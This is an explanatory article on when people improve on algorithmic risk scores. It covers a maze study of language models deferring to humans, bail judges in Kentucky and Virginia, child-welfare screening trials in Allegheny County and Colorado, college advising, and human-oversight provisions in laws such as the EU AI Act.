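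Li, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) tested in *Who Takes the Lead?* whether language models recognise when a person is better placed to act. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and the model decided who moved. Three of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve almost every maze alone. On the first move, these three involved the person 78% to 83% of the time when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person without much regard to who was closer.

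The stronger models were therefore good at detecting when a person could help. But the person's only advantage was a shorter route, and the model had access to the whole maze while the person saw only part of it. The four participants were also among the paper's authors. The experiment doesn't show whether a current model can detect when a caseworker has information the model lacks.

Average scores also don't show whether people can still improve decisions for a particular group. Suppose a model is right in 96% of cases in group A, which makes up 80% of all cases, and 76% in group B. A doctor is right in 74% of cases in group A and 82% in group B. The model is far better overall, at 92% against 75.6%. But passing group B's cases to the doctor raises overall accuracy to 93.2% and narrows the gap between the groups from 20 points to 14.

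A hospital could look for this kind of advantage by comparing patients who get the same score from the model. Suppose 100 patients have the same score, and the doctor thinks 40 of them are ill. If 18 of those 40 are ill, compared with 12 of the other 60, the doctor knows something that the score leaves out. The hospital would need to repeat the comparison within each group and find out whether each patient was actually ill, including those the doctor sent home.

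## What happened when people could overrule a score

Field studies of people who can overrule a model show how well those people use what they know. Most of these studies test ordinary risk scores rather than learned rules for who decides or when to advise, so the results apply most directly to systems that only advise. They also matter for any method that passes cases to people.

Judges have often widened racial gaps by overruling scores. Child-protection staff in one county, by contrast, caught many of the score's errors. In a large trial elsewhere, staff there seem to have made better decisions with a score than without one.

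### Judges who overruled risk scores

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments in which laypeople made predictions, such as a defendant's risk, with an algorithm's help. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that the advice could make predictions more accurate, but that people were usually wrong about when to depart from it and used it in racially biased ways. Green and Chen also tried several ways of presenting the score, some of which improved predictions, but participants misjudged the algorithm's accuracy and showed bias under all of them. In a later experiment by Noti and Chen, participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate showed a similar racial bias. These were online workers with no real defendant in front of them, so a judge might behave differently.

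From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky's pretrial tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. The Minneapolis Fed reports that 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges could already see a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to require anyone at low or moderate risk to post money bail before leaving jail.

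Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation. Relative to them, decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise could have come from judges who began considering the risk level only because of the policy. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the high-risk cutoff.

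Judges responded unevenly, however. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright reported that the lenient recommendations had widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions race. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two causes that Albright identified in 2019. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

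The first cause can open a gap even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose judges everywhere set no money bail for 40% of low-risk defendants, and a new recommendation raises this to 70% in one county and 50% in another. If 80% of white low-risk defendants and 40% of Black ones live in the first county, the rate becomes 66% for white defendants and 58% for Black ones. Persuading judges in the second county to follow the recommendation as often as judges in the first would close this eight-point gap, but training judges to treat the races alike would not.

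Two defendants with the same score can differ in ways that the judge sees and the score leaves out, so part of a gap in decisions at the same score could reflect real differences between cases. Albright's main results cover how judges decided but not whether their decisions were right.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores did not detectably reduce incarceration. Green cites an earlier version of their study, along with Albright's work on Kentucky, as evidence that introducing scores widened racial gaps because judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green describes these as gaps in pretrial detention, although Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing. In a simulation using Virginia records, Ge and colleagues also found that some judges followed lenient advice more often for white defendants.

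A 2018 brief on both states from the American Constitution Society reports that reforms based on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Albright found a large effect on bail decisions, which is compatible with the incarceration result because some defendants can pay money bail and would have left jail anyway.

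Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode the algorithm no more accurately than chance. Pretrial officers can also change a result. In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnography of these officers, Riley (2024) traces their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures, and concludes that risk assessments are unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity.

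### Hotline staff who saw the wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

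After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had turned some of the model's inputs into zeros, so staff had seen some wrong scores, although most were close to the correct ones. The fault created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. Their data cover 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice.

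Staff investigated almost 60% of cases whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with only about 30% of cases whose score in that range was correct or too high. Investigators' later findings suggest that staff were right to make this distinction. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

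Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They did so noticeably only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all cases marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, but 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. Lower on the scale, whether a score was inflated made little difference to how often they investigated. Staff therefore protected children whose risk the tool had understated more reliably than they spared families unnecessary investigations.

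Staff who ignored the tool would also have appeared to correct its errors. They could hear the call and read the records used to calculate the correct score, so their decisions would have tracked that score. But staff did not ignore the tool completely. After the launch, they still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score meant they needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

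De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the tool neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities. Staff investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children than before. Among the highest-risk cases, the investigation rate was unrelated to poverty in the family's neighbourhood.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared staff decisions with the corrected score and the investigators' decisions, not with what happened to the children. Investigators could make the same mistakes as the hotline staff, and nobody investigated the reports that staff dropped.

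### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) measured harm to children more directly, using hospital records. Their trial took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. About 170 workers took part, whereas the trial Imai and Jiang analysed covered one judge.

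The tool estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years and converted it into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. It didn't use race, ethnicity or the current allegation. Workers heard the full allegation before seeing the score, and the tool never recommended a decision.

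The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and its main analysis covers 4,681 children. The first time a household appeared, the system randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Random assignment by day or by report would have been simpler, but a family reported several times could then have switched groups. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where they could see it, so they used the tool at least that often.

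### Fewer hospital visits for injuries

Hospital visits are an imperfect sign of abuse or neglect, so Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of visit into a harm index. They counted visits starting 30 days after a child entered the trial, because an investigation can lead to medical care. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

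| Outcome | Average without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
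| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injury admissions, which the abstract highlights, is therefore not significant at the usual threshold, nor is the change in any other single kind of visit. The effect on the combined index only just meets the threshold. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, about nine times the tool's estimated effect.

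The fall in extreme cases has the strongest statistical support, but the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance. They had registered the six kinds of visit but not a way to combine them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, although a simple count of distinct visits fell by 13% with a p-value of 0.100. The tool did not significantly change how often someone reported a child again or a child entered foster care, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in foster care.

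For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to see the score while it was temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than those in the comparison group, which makes it more plausible that the score itself helped.

A programming error also disrupted the random assignment during the first months of the trial. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children whose original assignments the system had overwritten, and adjusted for family size because some later assignments depended on it. The remaining children in the two groups had similar recorded characteristics.

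### What happened to gaps between groups

Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food stamps suffered more harm than other children. Black children did too, but that estimate was very uncertain. All four estimated gaps were smaller with the tool, though none of the reductions was statistically significant.

| Group with more harm | Gap without the tool, in standard deviations | Estimated change in the gap | p-value |
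|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −80% | 0.101 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 0.11 | −55% | 0.172 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test of these changes, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error and withdrew it. They argue that the estimates still make a large increase in disparities by ethnicity, sex or income unlikely. This evidence is useful because some American states have held back such tools for fear of making inequality worse, but it does not show that the tool made outcomes more equal.

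The tool may also have reduced the racial gap in investigations. Without it, teams investigated Black children about 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. Among children with scores in the lower half, the gap was about 43 points without the tool and 2 points with it. Among those with scores in the upper half, the gap was about 11 points either way.

The change for low-scoring children is statistically significant in the main analysis, which divided the score in half, but not in the preregistered analysis, which used the full score from 1 to 20. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and one of the groups in the main comparison had only 23. Investigating fewer low-scoring Black children did not visibly increase harm among them, but an increase could easily go unnoticed in a group this small.

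### How the score seems to have helped

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could. With the score, they seem to have chosen better among children at each level of risk.

The best evidence comes from children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Their later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen a score, though this result was just short of statistical significance. Families were alike at the start whether or not the team saw a score, so lower harm among the children not investigated suggests that teams with scores had picked out more of those who needed help. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool. They did not normally know the score, so they probably did not search harder because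 of it.

Notes from the meetings suggest one reason. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, leaving them more time to ask how the current report fitted into it. The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those with notes containing expressions of uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately, and seeing any number might have reminded workers to consider the family's past.

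### The simulated algorithm acting alone

State law doesn't allow the algorithm alone to make these decisions. Some allegations require an investigation whatever the score, and others don't qualify for one. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated an algorithm that selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same number that the teams investigated.

The researchers knew the outcome when the simulated algorithm made the same decision as a team that had no tool. When the two disagreed, the researchers made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. If a team had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have skipped, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. If the algorithm would have investigated a child whom the team had skipped, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the child's recorded harm and tried many sizes of benefit.

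Suppose a team and the algorithm would each select 30 of 100 children for investigation but agree on only 12. Following the algorithm would add 18 children and drop 18 others. If each added investigation prevents 0.1 hospital visits, this method counts 1.8 prevented visits but ignores the effect of not investigating the dropped children. If investigations would have helped those children equally, the true gain would be zero.

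Even with this advantage, the algorithm's results were slightly worse than those of teams with the tool under realistic benefits, and about the same under very large ones. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show that workers with the tool prevented more harm than the algorithm alone would have, but it provides no evidence that removing the workers would have helped.

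Comparing investigation rates requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on what an investigation achieves. The algorithm alone would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than workers without the tool did. Teams with the tool had smaller gaps in investigation rates than the algorithm for all four groups, but some of these estimates are imprecise. The resulting gaps in harm did not differ significantly.

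Grimon and Mills also considered a milder form of automation, a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers lacked the tool and 0.1 above when they had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers with the tool had therefore already achieved most of what such a rule could offer.

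The model was at a disadvantage because it could not use the current allegation, which often decides whether an investigation is necessary, and because it predicted entry into foster care rather than harm. A model with more information and a better target might have performed better. The researchers' simulation of perfect foresight shows that, if investigations prevent a lot of harm, the teams' decisions could still have been improved.

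### What college advisers knew

Workers in Colorado seem to have used information that the model lacked. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied whether college advisers at Georgia State University could do the same. In a trial there, five specially trained advisers, who also used an early-warning system, gave intensive advice to 520 new students, while another 517 received ordinary advising. The first group's graduation rate after six years was 7% higher.

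The researchers paired students whose recorded data were nearly identical and tested whether the advisers' actions still predicted what happened next. Suppose that in each of 40 pairs, the adviser helped only one student plan a degree, and only one student then earned high grades. If planning were unrelated to grades, the advised student would be the one with high grades in about 20 pairs. There would be 30 or more such pairs by chance only about 0.1% of the time. A count that high would mean either that the advice affected grades or that the adviser had acted on something missing from the records.

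Five of the 20 kinds of action passed a test of this sort, and they made up two-thirds of the advisers' actions. Three of the five predicted worse results, probably because advisers had noticed that a student was in trouble. The advisers' notes mention many things an administrative database would miss. For example, one adviser chose classrooms close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult.

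Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test does not prove that advisers have expertise. Students who already plan to stay are more likely to ask for help with next term's schedule, so recommending a schedule would predict staying even if the advice were useless. The university also did not keep the risk scores, so nobody can tell when advisers departed from them. The tests pooled all students and did not measure gaps between groups.

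The better graduation rate cannot be credited to the early-warning system alone either. The specially trained advisers had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number. None of the ten other institutions in the same trial achieved a significant improvement.

### Why discretion helped in some places

One possible explanation is the information the person has. Staff in both child-protection studies knew the details of the current report, and Allegheny County's staff could also check the records behind the score. The results fit this explanation, but neither study varied what staff could see, so neither tested whether that information was the cause. Information also cannot be the whole explanation, because bail judges have information that their tools lack and still often override them badly.

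Some overrides may look worse than they are because people had aims that the study didn't measure. Virginia's judges seem to have had goals besides preventing crime, so their choices may look like mistakes in a study that counts only reoffending. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills measured harm to children, which is close to what the workers were trying to prevent. Workers there also had a good reason to leave some high-scoring children alone, since in the previous year investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score. These interpretations come from patterns in the decisions, and no study tested them by changing people's aims.

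Team decisions may have helped in Colorado, where every team member had to agree. Some gaps between groups narrowed more when larger teams used the tool, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, and the tool's effect on overall harm did not clearly differ by team size. The study also did not compare teams with people deciding alone. A team may not be essential, since individual call workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores.

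Some studies have tested more directly how the presentation of a score affects decisions. Albright found that adding a recommendation to an existing risk level can by itself change judges' decisions. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation, but the study did not measure judges' fear of blame. Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score in experiments, and none removed bias. Format alone is unlikely to explain why the child-protection tools worked better, because their formats differed. Colorado's tool showed only scores, while Allegheny County's also marked the highest-risk cases for a supervisor's approval.

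Limited capacity may also matter, though these studies did not test it. Child-protection agencies can investigate only so many families, and the share they investigated barely changed after they introduced a tool. Staff who overruled a low score for one family therefore had less time for another. Bail judges face no comparable limit and can override every recommendation to release, so their caution can more easily raise detention rates.

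### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

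Green argues that these policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's output well, which they often can't do. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an agency can have someone approve the output without thinking. Discretion doesn't reliably help either, since people tend to accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, and one of its usual components, the freedom to overrule an algorithm, already exists in most courts.

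Green thinks the requirement can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets its makers blame the official who failed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

The evidence on judges largely supports Green's view that letting officials overrule a score is a poor safeguard. Green acknowledges Allegheny County as an exception, but staff there were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Grimon and Mills add a second exception, although their main result is that workers did better with a score than without one. The case for a law on human oversight depends more on whether people improve on the algorithm, and their trial found no significant difference in harm between the two.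 The results on investigation rates are more encouraging, because workers avoided some of the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that the algorithm would have caused.

Oversight can therefore work, but a legislature cannot assume that it will. Green wants agencies to provide evidence like the Colorado trial, but such evidence is hard to get. After the trial had run for 17 months and included thousands of children, the effects on Black children were still very uncertain, and a smaller agency would learn even less from its own trial.

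The European Union has kept human oversight as a central requirement. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission called oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 of the Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

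These rules go further than a right to overrule the algorithm, and they address several of the weaknesses Green describes. But they do not explicitly require a trial showing that the overseers catch errors or treat groups equally.

The duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to the *National Law Review*'s July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation's limits on solely automated decisions already apply.
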